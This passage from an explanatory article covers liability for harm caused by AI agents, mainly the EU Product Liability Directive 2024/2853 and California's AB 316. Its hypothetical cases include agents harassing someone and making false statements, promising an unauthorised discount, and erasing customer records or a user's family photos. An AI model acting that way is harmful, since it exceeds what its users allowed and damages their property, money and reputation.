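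The collector could cross the boundary without noticing. If he began selling records regularly for profit, his activity would start to look professional. The exclusion also doesn't protect him from other laws. The person he pestered could still complain under national rules on harassment, and a victim of false statements could sue for defamation. In California, AB 316 would prevent a hobbyist from arguing in his defense that the agent acted autonomously, because it applies to anyone who used the AI.

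### Product liability from 9 December 2026

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, is aimed at manufacturers. Member states must bring it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. A 1985 directive continues to apply to earlier products. Under both, an injured person can claim compensation for a defective product without proving that the manufacturer was careless.

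The new directive expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems and cloud programs, which settles an old argument about whether a program without a physical object could count. A manufacturer that still controls a product after the sale can also be liable for defects that appear later, such as those caused by a faulty update or the lack of a necessary security update. This matters for agents because their makers can change them every week.

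Claimants still have to prove that the product was defective and caused their damage, which could be very difficult with a language model. The directive therefore lets courts order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and presume a defect if it refuses. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.

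The directive wouldn't help Maria, because it lets people claim compensation for death, injury, damaged property, and lost or corrupted data, but not for a purely financial loss such as a missing discount. It also wouldn't help the shop if the agent erased its customer records, since it excludes data used for professional purposes. A private user whose agent destroyed the only copies of her family photographs might have a claim if the loss was caused by a defect in the software rather than by her own careless instruction.

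She would need a commercial manufacturer to claim against. The directive excludes free and open-source software that its makers develop or supply outside a commercial activity. Whether this covers OpenClaw depends on how its makers supply it, but a company that built OpenClaw into a product for sale could be liable for defects in it. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and supplies it to others can also count as a manufacturer. A shop that adds a checklist for its own use probably wouldn't count, but a consultant who rewrites the agent and sells it to twenty shops might.

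The shop therefore bears the cost of Maria's discount unless its supplier contract or insurance shifts the loss to someone else. Standard supplier terms often limit claims against the supplier. Before relying on a liability policy, the owner should ask the insurer in writing whether the policy covers promises an agent makes without review, because a policy written for employees' mistakes may leave that unclear.
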